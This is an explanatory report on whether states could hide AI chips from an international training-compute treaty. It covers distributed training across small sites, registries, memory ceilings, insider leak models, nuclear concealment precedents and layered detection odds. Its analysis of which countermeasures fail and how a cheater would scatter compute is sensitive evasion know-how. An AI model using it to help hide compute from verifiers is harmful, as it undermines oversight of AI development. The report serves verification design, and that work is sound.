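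Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is half of 10²⁴ but a two-hundredth of 10²⁶. The simulator's main efficiency factors come from even smaller experiments, with up to 16 billion parameters and 16 copies. Rahman extrapolates them by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of copies. The first rows of the table are therefore close to what developers have done, but the last rows are educated guesses. Under more conservative assumptions about splitting a model between sites, the quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 sites would be 49% lower. However, the SPlus result suggests that the penalty for many copies could be smaller than Rahman assumes.

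The 10²⁶ row also requires an implausible amount of text. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so the row's 180-billion-parameter model would have to process about 235 trillion tokens, 16 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Rahman acknowledges that the simulator ignores any shortage of data, but estimates that the run would need tens of trillions of tokens. That estimate fits the 10²⁵ run, which needs about 29 trillion, much better. Repeating the same text many times would make the model worse than the table shows.

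The efficiency column also does not show a large loss in the last two rows. At 40% of their 8-bit speed, which matches the rest of the table, 75,296 H100s would perform about 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 740 days. Rahman's figures imply that the scattered network performs only about 2.5 × 10²⁶. The chips would apparently spend more than 90% of their time waiting for data from other sites. In a single cluster, the same chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 19 days.

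### Would it take tens of thousands of sites?

MIRI argued in April 2026 that a distributed training network would need "tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians visiting each one", and that it would be impossible to guarantee that everyone involved stayed silent. No configuration in Rahman's table is that large. The closest is for runs near 10²⁶ FLOP, which take 4,706 sites over two years. Finishing in six months would take at least four times as many, or about 19,000. Matching the quality of a centralised 10²⁶ FLOP run would also take far more sites than the table shows.

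MIRI's draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Two small sites could complete a run of about that size in two years, and eight or nine could do it in six months. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take only 34 sites over two years.

Each additional site adds to the risk of discovery. If every site had an independent 1% chance of exposure during the run, the chance of the network being discovered would be 2% with two sites, 29% with 34, and almost 100% with 625. Larger networks also need more maintenance. At the failure rate that Meta reported for Llama 3.1, one per 50,000 chip-hours, 32 chips would have a fault about every two months, while 75,296 chips would have 36 a day, spread over thousands of sites.

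### A limit on memory

MIRI added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes per unregistered cluster to its definition, which reduces the largest model that fits on one from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. The limit should cause ordinary users little trouble, since research workstations and standard eight-chip servers with 640 gigabytes are well below it.

According to MIRI, the change "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. In a paper published the following month, Rahman gives the same fivefold increase in sites for equal model quality, but puts the extra cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run at roughly 50%. That is about $15 million, which wouldn't deter a government.

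The ceiling also doesn't affect every run. The configurations for 10²⁴ FLOP, GPT-5 and 10²⁶ FLOP already use sites of 16 H100s, which is exactly the limit. The ceiling hinders the runs in between, from DeepSeek-V3 to Llama 3.1-405B, which would need more sites and so give inspectors and informants more to find.

### Finding the network

Rahman rated six countermeasures by how well they would work against private developers and against states:

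| Countermeasure | Against private developers | Against states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry with location checks | high | medium |
| Memory ceiling | medium | medium |
| Short-notice inspections | medium | medium |
| Programs for informants | high | low |
| Caps on internet speed | high | low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | very low | very low |

These are one researcher's judgments, but it is notable that none of the six gets a high rating against a state.

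Rahman expects a chip registry to be especially effective because scattered training needs more chips than a single cluster would. For a 10²⁵ FLOP training run at 100 Mbps, the hardware costs about three times as much. Taking that many chips from a registered stock would leave a larger gap in the records, and the verifier would be alerted if many chips stopped responding to location checks at once. The weak point is older hardware that can't run such checks. Google researchers showed in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) that a run can combine different generations of chips without losing quality, so a state could add unregistered old chips to any newer ones it had obtained.

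Some chip designs would allow fast communication only within an approved group of chips. Rahman writes that this would directly block the traffic between sites that DiLoCo needs. That seems doubtful, because DiLoCo was designed to work without fast links. To block it, the restriction would have to cover slow connections as well.

Slower internet connections would make the training more expensive. In the simulator, the hardware for 10²⁵ FLOP costs $13 million at 1,000 Mbps, $31 million at 100 Mbps and $2.8 billion at 10 Mbps. But capping connection speeds is not a promising way to prevent it, because a government can give its own sites whatever connections it likes, and a general cap would also have to slow down ordinary households. Monitoring traffic is no more promising, since most of it is encrypted and a site needs less bandwidth than an average American home connection provides.

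Financial investigators could trace the hardware purchases. A private company in a market economy would find it hard to buy $441 million of hardware, the cost of the Llama-sized run, unnoticed. Splitting the purchase into small orders may not help, because banks already look for customers who divide transactions to avoid reporting rules. But a state can pay through agencies and banks it controls, so foreign investigators would have to look for the sellers. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would be looking for purchases of $1.6 million, an ordinary sum for a university or a hospital.

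Inspectors who found one site might learn where the others are from its equipment, records or staff. But they might struggle to prove a violation, because a site with 16 H100s is legal under MIRI's draft unless it works with others, and the owner could deny that it does. Rahman and Tajdari have developed software that recognises training from a chip's memory use and power consumption, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), but it needs access to the running chip.

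Closing one site wouldn't necessarily stop the training either, because Google's method lets the remaining sites continue when one drops out. In simulations with 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the system used 88% of its capacity for useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can adjust to failures. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors visit all suspected sites at the same time.

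### From the largest building to the total number of chips

If scattered chips can train a model together, the largest building that escapes notice no longer limits the size of a covert training run. The limit depends on how many chips the verifier has failed to locate and how much of their work survives the scattering:

largest covert run = unlocated chips × FLOP per chip × efficiency

Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a concealed facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. That limit applies to each site, and a state could have several.

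Site size still affects efficiency. A single cluster of 100,000 H100e would deliver about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. The same chips divided among ten sites might deliver 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, if the links were good and the loss were close to the factor of 1.5 that Epoch AI estimates for eight sites. Training across a few large sites is plausible. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

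By Rahman's figures, the same 100,000 H100e split into sites of 16 chips with 100 Mbps links would deliver less than 10²⁶ FLOP a year. A verifier who could reliably find any site with more than 16 chips would reduce the compute available to a covert run on this many chips by more than a factor of ten, even without finding any of the small sites. A verifier who could find only sites above 10 megawatts would reduce it by about a third.

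Scattering chips hampers some kinds of AI work much less than others. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving a score, and separate sites can generate the attempts with little communication. According to Epoch AI, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Running a finished model requires no link between sites, as long as each site can hold a copy. A state that already had a capable model could therefore make good use of chips too scattered to train a new one.

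## Would the people involved give it away?

A state hiding chips needs people to buy, install and repair them, and a team of researchers to decide what they compute. Any of these people might alert the verifier, on purpose or by accident. Splitting the chips among many small sites makes each site harder to detect, but more people usually come into contact with the chips.

Three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe work mainly through people: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. They need little new technology, so a verifier could use them while engineers are still testing sensors and secure chips. Their main weakness is that the suspected state can often choose, watch and threaten the people they depend on.

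### How a verifier could reach insiders

Whistleblower programs offer insiders protection and often money. The American securities regulator pays 10–30% of the penalties that a tip brings in. Wasil and colleagues cite Merrill Lynch, which paid $415 million in 2016 after three insiders revealed that it had misused customers' money. The insiders received $83 million.

An employee of a secret government project would have a harder time reporting a violation. If the state has put cameras in the office and tampered with the computers, even good encryption won't protect a message. Baker and colleagues would therefore require the state to send relevant employees on regular visits to a nearby building secured by the verifier. All visits would be the same length, so that nobody could identify the whistleblower. Employees could also check what their employer had declared about their work, on a screen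 hidden from both sides' officials. An engineer who knew of no violation might still notice that a project had used far more chips than the state had declared.

Interviewers could use the same visits to look for contradictions between employees' accounts. This can work even on people who don't want to reveal anything, because a group has to keep a false story consistent under repeated questioning. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

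The visits would miss the staff of a hidden data center, because the state wouldn't put them on the list. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the list with publications, social media and the usual team size for such work. They add that people on an incomplete list could report who is missing. That is plausible for a laboratory of a few hundred people, but much less so for TSMC or Amazon's cloud business, which each have about 100,000 employees.

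A verifier could also track where leading researchers work and ask questions when several drop out of sight. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that this suggested a secret bomb project. Tracking is easiest in small fields. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, the people a state might need to defeat monitoring devices on chips. Far more people can train large models, and many already work for companies that publish little. A state could also give researchers covert work while they keep their official jobs.

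Intelligence agencies can recruit agents, intercept communications and break into computers without the suspected state's permission. Baker and colleagues would leave this work to national agencies, because an international inspectorate with its own spies would create new risks for every member. Smaller states would then have to rely on the great powers to watch each other. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important, partly because it will flood other channels with disinformation. But counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their agents.

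### Who would have to know?

Baker and colleagues list the kinds of employees who might know about undeclared compute, but don't estimate how many there would be. Besides researchers and officials, the list includes the people who build, guard and maintain the data center, the suppliers of chips and energy, and staff in finance and purchasing.

The technical reports on three well-known models name 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. A covert project could manage without some of these people, such as safety testers, but the lists probably omit most of the people who build and run data centers.

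The table gives rough guesses for 100,000 H100s in three arrangements. The number of researchers is assumed to be about half the number of GPT-4 contributors. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3.1, the chips would have 48 faults a day. At a single site, about 20 technicians could handle those if each fixed four per shift. The other 80 people in the single-site row are operators and guards.

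| | One site | Ten sites | 6,250 sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips at each site | 100,000 | 10,000 | 16 |
| Researchers and engineers | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Officials, managers and buyers | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Technicians, operators and guards | 100 | 500 | 6,250 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 6,500 |

The last column depends heavily on the assumption that each small site has one informed person. MIRI's argument that a large scattered network couldn't guarantee everyone's silence is strong if the local hosts understand what they are hosting. If they believe they are looking after ordinary servers, perhaps only 300 people know the secret. The hosts could still report the machines if the verifier offered the public a reward for finding unregistered AI chips.

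### A simple model of leaks

Suppose everyone who knows the secret has the same small chance *p* of exposing it in any year, independently of the others. Then:

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(people × years)

For a project that lasts two years, the formula gives these results:

| *p* per person per year | 300 people | 700 people | 6,500 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 in a million | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5% |
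| 1 in 10,000 | 6% | 13% | 73% |
| 2.5 in 10,000 | 14% | 30% | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 45% | 75% | almost 100% |

So the chance that the people involved would expose a single large site could be anywhere from negligible to nearly even, depending on a number that nobody has measured for a project like this.

The best-known attempt to estimate *p* comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) asked whether a conspiracy such as a faked moon landing could have stayed secret. He used a very similar formula, which gives almost the same results for groups of a few hundred people, and fitted it to three secrets that insiders had exposed.

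| Secret | People | Years | Estimated *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM, the internet surveillance program of the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| Unreliable forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out, and solved for *p*. With the lowest of the three values, 2,531 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5% risk of exposure. With the FBI value, the limit would be about 42 people.

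The low values are probably too low for the cases they describe, because Grimes deliberately used generous head counts, such as the NSA's entire staff for PRISM. If only 1,000 people knew about the program, *p* was about 1.2 in 10,000, 30 times his estimate.

The choice of cases may instead make the estimates too high for secrets in general, because a secret that everyone kept can't appear in the sample. Grimes accepts that this is possible but expects his generous head counts to outweigh it. He also notes that even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly, but Watergate has the same problem because it too was exposed. All these cases are also American, and *p* could be much lower in a state that controls the press and can punish a leaker's family.

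*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* presents a later version of the model that allows the number of people to change over time, which matters for a new building. Suppose 1,000 builders spend a year on the single large site and understand its purpose. Because they still know the secret during the two years of operation, they add 3,000 person-years in total to the original 600. At a leak rate of 2.5 in 10,000 per person per year, the chance of exposure rises from 14% to 59%. Builders who think they are working on an ordinary data center add much less risk.

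The American project to build the first atomic bomb is a useful test because it was so large. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* puts its peak workforce at nearly 129,000. At the FBI value of *p*, a secret shared by that many people would leak about 32 times a year. Yet the public learned of the bomb from the American government in August 1945. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* says the government released a detailed official history five days after Hiroshima. Most of the workers hadn't known what they were building, so the number of people keeping the secret was far smaller than the workforce.

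Soviet intelligence knew about the Manhattan Project long before the public did. American counterintelligence agents posed as hotel clerks, electricians and exterminators to investigate suspects, but FAS's *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US* notes that several Soviet agents and sympathisers penetrated the project anyway. A state can therefore hide a project from the public and still fail to hide it from its main rival.

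### How long did hidden nuclear sites stay hidden?

Secret nuclear programs are the closest precedent for a state hiding AI compute from inspectors. The table gives the approximate time from the start of the work until the public found out. A centrifuge is a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium.

| Program or site | Size | Hidden from the public | What revealed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
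| Iraq's enrichment program | thousands of staff at several sites | 9 years, until 1991 | inspections after the Gulf War, helped by a defector |
| Natanz, Iran | designed for about 50,000 centrifuges | 1–2 years, until 2002 | a dissident group, probably after American intelligence had found it |
| Fordow, Iran | designed for about 3,000 centrifuges | 2–3 years, until 2009 | Western intelligence |
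| Syria's reactor | about 25 MW of heat | 6 years, until 2007 | Israeli and American intelligence |
| Yongbyon enrichment plant, North Korea | about 2,000 centrifuges | 18 months, until 2010 | North Korea showed it to visiting Americans |
| Kangson, North Korea (suspected enrichment plant) | one large building | 15 years, until 2018 | independent analysts, years after American intelligence |

Intelligence agencies usually found out first. After the announcement of Fordow, American officials said they had known about it for several years. Iran reported the plant to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shortly before Western governments went public, but reportedly only after learning that Western intelligence had discovered it. Syria had disguised its reactor as an ordinary building, but in 2007 Israel obtained photographs from inside that confirmed it was a reactor.

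International inspectors did much worse on their own. Baker examined four states where the IAEA investigated undeclared nuclear facilities, and the agency's ordinary procedures were not the main reason for any of the investigations. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence services. In Iraq, it had exceptional powers because the country had just lost a war.

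Iraq's program is a reason not to use American leak rates for a police state. If 5,000 people had understood the program for nine years, the FBI value of *p* would predict 11 leaks. Foreign agencies picked up hints but missed most of the program. Either far fewer people understood it or Iraqis were much less likely to talk.

An intelligence agency's discovery may be enough if the verifier is a rival state ready to act alone. Persuading other governments is harder, because intelligence agencies rarely reveal their sources and sometimes make mistakes. In 2002 American agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Baker suggests that IAEA investigations can give an agency's findings international credibility, but this can be slow. Israel bombed a building in Syria in 2007, and the IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that it was "very likely" a reactor.

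This record has the same bias as Grimes's sample, since it includes only sites that were found. Baker gives two reasons to think that few successful weapons programs are missing from it. States that build a bomb usually want others to know, for deterrence or prestige, and new governments often reveal their predecessors' secrets. The first reason is weaker for AI. A state that had secretly trained a powerful model might prefer to use it quietly, and any announcement would come only after verification had failed.

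### What carries over to AI?

The biggest difference is how quickly a hidden AI project could finish. Every site in the table stayed hidden from the public for at least a year, while 100,000 H100s in one cluster could repeat GPT-5's training in about three weeks. A verifier that detected the cluster as quickly as the fastest nuclear case would still be far too late to stop a run of that size. It would have a better chance against a project that needed its hidden chips for years.

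AI projects may need fewer specialists as AI takes over more of the research. Baker and colleagues expect this to weaken every verification layer that relies on people, though managers and data center staff may remain. In the example of the single large site, cutting the research team from 150 to 20 would lower the two-year chance of exposure from 14% to 8%, at a *p* of 2.5 in 10,000. The drop is limited because technicians, guards and officials make up half of the original group. Developers could also train AI systems that do engineering work to report violations. A state could remove that training, but the people who removed it could report having done so.

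Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, raise a similar worry, that AI could replace some of the experts a secret nuclear weapons program now has to recruit. In their model, detection starts well ahead of concealment, at 50 to 20 on an abstract scale. They based these values on what they see as the expert consensus, so the values aren't independent evidence that detection is ahead.

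Inspectors would also find it harder to confirm a tip about chips than one about uranium. Uranium leaves particles behind, and IAEA samples from three suspected sites in Iran contained some that the government struggled to explain. AI chips leave no comparable trace. If a state moved them out before inspectors arrived, the inspectors might be able to tell that the empty building had been a data center, but not what kind of chips it had held.

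Ordinary data centers also provide cover, because a technician in a hidden AI data center might believe that it belongs to a bank or runs a legal military network, and would then have nothing to report. An engineer in a hidden nuclear plant can guess that something is wrong, because a state rarely has a peaceful reason to hide one.

The narrow supply chain helps the verifier because many of the people who make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment work outside the suspected country, where its government can't easily silence them. A hardware specialist told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because it requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. Secretly altering chips to defeat monitoring would therefore be risky. Suppliers can tell the verifier much less about where a state has put chips it bought years ago.

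Foreign agencies are also already watching AI companies and the chip trade, so they can recruit sources before an agreement gives anyone a reason to hide chips. A state that expected this would restrict its covert project to a small, carefully vetted group, and some of those sources would lose their access when the verifier most needed their information.

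## How do the layers combine into one estimate?

To keep chips hidden, a state has to get past chip accounting, satellite searches, possible informants and foreign spies at the same time. The fullest attempt to combine these layers into one estimate is the supplement on covert projects to *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, AI smarter than humans in every way. *AI 2040* calls its plan "a recommendation, not a prediction", though the events that follow the deal are meant as predictions.

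The supplement estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". This is an 80% interval, so it leaves a one-in-five chance that the true share is outside that range. The estimate assumes that the US carries out the plan's policies competently.

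Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, outlines those policies in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centers that the other side can audit. Most existing chips are in data centers too large to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest. Most of the reduction in how much compute a state could hide therefore comes from chip accounting. Its contribution would probably be smaller in China, where sales records are less reliable.

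### From percentages to chips

At least four figures from this analysis are in circulation, and they look inconsistent. One author estimates the world's stock at the start of 2029 in the scenario at about 200 million H100e, ten times the stock at the end of 2025. The table uses that total to convert between shares and chips.

| Figure | H100e | Share of 200 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low end of the interval | 200,000 | 0.1% |
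| Covert project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Median estimate | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| High end of the interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% |
| Alexander's version | 3 million | 1.5% |

The 500,000 figure is an assumption for one branch of the story. It is a third of the median but well inside the interval, so the two numbers don't conflict.

The median is higher than expected. When an interval spans a factor of 14, the median is usually near its geometric middle, which here is 0.37% of the world's stock, or about 750,000 H100e. The timing of the deal may explain the difference. If the world's stock had doubled to 400 million H100e by the time the deal took effect, 0.37% would be 1.5 million. The stock doubles in about 11 months at the scenario's growth rate, so a deal in late 2029 would fit.

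Alexander writes that the plan is expected to track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is just above the top of the interval, so it makes more sense as a cautious upper figure than as a best guess. He also applies the 98.5% to China's chips alone. About 10% of the world's AI compute is in China today. If that were still true in 2029, China would have 20 million H100e, and 1.5% of them would be 300,000, a tenth of what 1.5% of the world's chips would be. The median of 1.5 million would be 7.5% of China's total.

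An author warns that the 1.5 million is "before accounting for detection", which seems to contradict the supplement's condition that the US gets no unambiguous evidence. Most likely the condition applies while China is diverting chips, and the warning applies to the years afterwards, when the chips are running and people are working with them. One of the authors also thinks it very likely, though not certain, that the US would eventually detect a project of 500,000 H100e, even without new technology such as reliable lie detectors.

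### How sure are the authors?

Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a post on further research, reports that many members of the team that made the estimate had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. He thinks further work could improve the analysis significantly. His open questions include whether governments or companies could do something soon to make covert projects much less viable.

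Readers also disagreed. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project of 100,000 chips at over 70%. The critic was describing a world in which governments had already destroyed the factories that make advanced chips and would presumably be watching each other closely. An *AI 2040* author replied that it wasn't obvious how covert projects would turn out in such a world.

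The same critic doubted that either government would try to cheat, since a real fear of AI would have led both to sign the deal. Another participant answered that each government would still gain power from an AI more capable than the deal allowed. The supplement's interval describes what China could obtain if it tried, so it doesn't settle whether China would try.

It also covers only cheating by China. An American effort would start from a much larger stock, since about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States. Hiding 1% of that stock would yield seven times as many chips as hiding 1% of China's.

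### Multiplying the chances of escape

Wasil and colleagues compare layered verification to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a violation gets through the whole stack only where the holes line up. If the layers fail independently of each other, the chance of escaping all of them is the product of the chances of escaping each one:

chance of staying hidden = e₁ × e₂ × e₃ × …

where e₁ is the chance that the first layer misses the violation, e₂ the chance that the second does, and so on.

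The example below applies this to three hidden stocks, each in use for two years. The small stock is in one existing building that draws about 10 megawatts, the medium one is at a single site of about 100 megawatts, and the large one is spread across ten such sites. The values are illustrative. The row for insiders is calculated with the leak model, using a 2.5 in 10,000 annual risk per person for 150, 300 and 1,300 people. The other rows are guesses based roughly on the evidence for each layer.

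| Chance that the layer misses the stock | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 1 million H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip accounting | 98% | 90% | 50% |
| Satellite images and power records | 95% | 70% | 20% |
| Insiders | 93% | 86% | 52% |
| Foreign intelligence | 90% | 60% | 25% |
| All four | 78% | 33% | 1% |

The best single layer finds the medium stock 40% of the time, and the layers together find it two-thirds of the time. Even four layers together usually miss the small stock.

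Interpolating between the table's columns also gives the figure a treaty needs, which is how much compute a state could hide with a given chance of success. A state that accepted a 50% chance could hide about 32,000 H100e for two years. One that accepted a 10% chance could try to hide about 230,000, while one that insisted on a 90% chance couldn't hide even 10,000. The amount therefore varies by more than a factor of 20 with the state's tolerance for risk, even when the satellites and spies looking for it are the same.

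### Which assumption matters most?

The next table varies one assumption at a time for the medium stock. The baseline chance of staying hidden is 33%.

| Assumption | Range tried | Chance of staying hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time in use | 5 years to 6 months | 7% to 70% |
| Chance that foreign intelligence misses it | 20% to 95% | 11% to 51% |
| Chance that images and power records miss it | 30% to 95% | 14% to 44% |
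| Chance that chip accounting misses it | 20% to 100% | 7% to 36% |
| Annual leak risk per person | 1 in 1,000 to 4 in a million | 21% to 38% |

The chance of staying hidden depends most on how long the state uses the chips. The calculation spreads the risk from satellites, insiders and spies evenly over the two years and counts the risk from chip accounting once, at the start. If the state needed the chips for only three weeks, about as long as it would take to repeat GPT-5's training, the chance of staying hidden would be 87%. That figure excludes the risk of detection while the chips are in storage beforehand, when there is less to see but people already know about them.

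Foreign intelligence comes second, mainly because little is known about it. Koopmanschap and Barten write that the smallest facility a verifier could find depends on what intelligence agencies achieve by combining all their methods, which is "hard to estimate from public information". If the critic's 70% chance of discovery by espionage applied here, the result would fall from 33% to 16%.

The worst case for chip accounting barely changes the estimate, because the baseline already assumes that accounting misses the stock nine times out of ten. The best case cuts the chance of staying hidden to 7%, as much as extending the search to five years does. Governments can also improve chip accounting more than any other layer before an agreement. The leak rate matters least, even across the 250-fold range tried, because only 300 people know about the site. It would matter far more if 6,500 people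 knew.

The product overstates the verifier's chances because the layers can fail for the same reasons. A state that closes its airspace, censors its press and punishes informants weakens several layers at once. Suppose there is an even chance that the country is either very closed or fairly open. In the closed case, the state escapes satellites 95% of the time, insiders 99% and spies 95%. In the open case, the figures are 45%, 73% and 25%. The averages match the table, but the medium stock's chance of staying hidden rises from 33% to 44%.

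Layers can also help each other, which the product ignores. A shortfall in the chip count gives spies a reason to look for hidden chips, and a satellite operator can use an informant's tip to decide where to point the camera. Clues from different layers can also add up, even if each is too weak to prove anything alone. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is cheating, and then finds a clue that is five times as likely if the rival is cheating as if it isn't. The chance rises to 36%. A second independent clue of the same strength raises it to 74%, and a third to 93%.

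The *AI 2040* supplement counts only "unambiguous" evidence, and whether three such clues would qualify is a political decision. With the same equipment, a government that would act at 74% confidence has a much better verification system than one that waits for a photograph of the chips.

### Secret work on declared chips

A complete estimate also includes declared chips that a state secretly uses for forbidden work. The verifier knows where these chips are and can check the training snapshots on a random sample of them, as Shavit proposed. If a share *f* of the chips has done forbidden work, *n* random checks find at least one such chip with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, the same formula as for sampling registered chips.

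Suppose a state declares 2 million H100e and misuses 0.5% of them, the equivalent of 10,000 hidden H100e. If inspectors make 460 random checks in a month, they have a 90% chance of finding the misuse. With 50 checks a month, the chance is 22% in the first month and 78% over six months if the misuse continues.

As long as the checks work, misusing compute is much harder to sustain than hiding the same amount. At 460 checks a month, a state that wanted a 90% chance of avoiding detection for six months could misuse only about 76 of its 2 million H100e.

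The weak point is the reliability of each check. If the snapshots are too rare, or the owner can forge the records, an inspector may examine a misused chip and notice nothing. A check that recognises misuse only one time in five reduces the monthly chance of detection from 90% to 37%. Wasil and colleagues caution that nobody has yet established how well some methods based on special hardware perform in practice.

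Measuring power use would be less intrusive but also less precise. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that a power meter and a check of the declared work's number format would give a verifier only a loose worst-case limit on covert work. A chip doesn't use a fixed amount of electricity per operation, so the same meter reading is compatible with different amounts of computing. The meter also can't show which number format the covert work uses.

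The verifier can tighten the limit with more information. The chips could report their clock speeds in a form the owner can't falsify, the facility could lock the speeds, or an external sensor might read them from the chips' electromagnetic signals. Knowing what kind of covert work to expect would also help, but that requires an assumption about what the cheater wants.

How much the misuse of declared chips matters depends on the size of the declared stock. In the scenario, which assumes 200 million H100e worldwide, diverting 1% of China's share would yield about 200,000 H100e, well below the median estimate for China's hidden stock. Diverting 1% of the American share would yield about 1.4 million. In the country with most of the world's chips, misuse could therefore be as serious a problem as hidden data centers.

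### Why the published figures differ

The newest relevant figure comes from *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a December 2026 article in the newsletter SemiAnalysis, which reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If these were all H100s, they would amount to between 1 and 1.5 million H100e, depending on how much of the power goes to servers and networking. Many are probably newer chips that do more computing per watt, which would make the total higher. That is well above Epoch AI's median for smuggling, but Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025. If smugglers kept the same share of a growing market, the smuggled total would reach about 2 million H100e by the end of 2026, so the two figures are compatible.

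The table puts this figure beside the main published estimates.

| Source | Figure | What it measures | Is detection counted? | Date | Who hides, who looks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | 10,000–100,000 H100e | single site that can't be ruled out | yes, by judgment | 2026 | any state; all detection methods |
| Scher and colleagues | 100,000 H100e is "hard to hide" | single site | yes, by judgment | 2025 | any state; treaty inspectors |
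| Koopmanschap and Barten | about 1 million H100e | upper bound on unlocated chips worldwide | no | end of 2025 | all owners; public data |
| Epoch AI | 660,000 H100e (290,000 to 1.6 million) | total smuggled into China | no | end of 2025 | mostly traders; export officials |
| Nanos and colleagues | over 1.5 gigawatts | restricted Nvidia chips that reached China | no | late 2026 | mostly traders; export officials |
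| *AI 2040* supplement | 0.1–1.4% of world compute; median 1.5 million H100e | total stock | only while China diverts the chips | 2029 | China; a competent US |
| *AI 2040* scenario | 500,000 H100e | stock of one covert project | assumed to escape | 2029 | China; a competent US |
| Rahman | 32 H100e for 10²⁴ FLOP; 75,296 for 10²⁶ | two-year training run on small sites | no | 2026 | private developers or states; sites below the registration limit |

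Much of the spread comes from the date. The *AI 2040* figures are for a world with ten times as much AI compute as existed at the end of 2025. The same shares of the 2025 stock would be 20,000 to 280,000 H100e, with a median of 150,000. That overlaps heavily with Koopmanschap and Barten's range for a single site, although the two estimates measure different things.

The forecast for 2029 is also uncertain. In the forecast, the world's compute grows from 20 million to 200 million H100e in three years, or by a factor of about 2.15 a year, which is slower than the recent factor of 2.6. If the recent rate continued, the world would have about 350 million H100e at the start of 2029, and the supplement's interval would run from 350,000 to 4.9 million.

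Another large part of the difference is that one estimate is for a single site and the other is for a state's total. A state could hold 1.5 million H100e at 15 sites of 100,000 each, the upper limit of what Koopmanschap and Barten think might escape notice at one site, so both estimates can be right. But the 15 sites might not all stay hidden. If each independently had a 70% chance of escaping satellites and power records, as in the illustrative table, the chance that all 15 escaped would be 0.5%. In practice, a state would probably use similar concealment methods at every site, so the true chance would be higher, but one discovery might expose the others.

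Smuggling is harder to reconcile with the supplement. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute, 660,000 H100e, was about 3.3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and about a third of China's. If a deal had taken effect then and China had left only half of those chips out of its declaration, the hidden stock would have been 1.6% of the world total. Even without any Huawei chips, that is above the top of the supplement's interval.

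The share could be smaller in 2029 because the chips smuggled so far are scattered among many buyers and will be a small part of a much larger stock (660,000 is 0.33% of 200 million). But smuggling has continued, and at 4% of each year's production, the share would stay well above the supplement's interval. The supplement's low figures depend on the US enforcing the rules much better than it has so far. If a verifier expects enforcement to continue as it is, 1.4% is too low an upper limit.

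Rahman's figures are for the chips a training run would need, whereas the other estimates are of how many a state could hide. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP over two years would need 32 H100e across two sites, which is far below every estimate of hidden compute in the table. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 75,296 H100e across 4,706 sites. A state could conceivably hide a stock that large, but not easily at that many sites.

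## What could the hidden compute achieve as algorithms improve?

A hidden stock that is too small for a dangerous training run today could be large enough in a few years, even if the state never adds a chip, because its effective compute grows as algorithms and data improve. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), calculates effective compute by multiplying physical compute by the gain in efficiency. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years:

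effective compute = physical compute × *g*ᵗ

The table applies this to a fixed stock of 100,000 H100e. Each entry is the number of H100e that a developer using today's methods would need to get equally good results.

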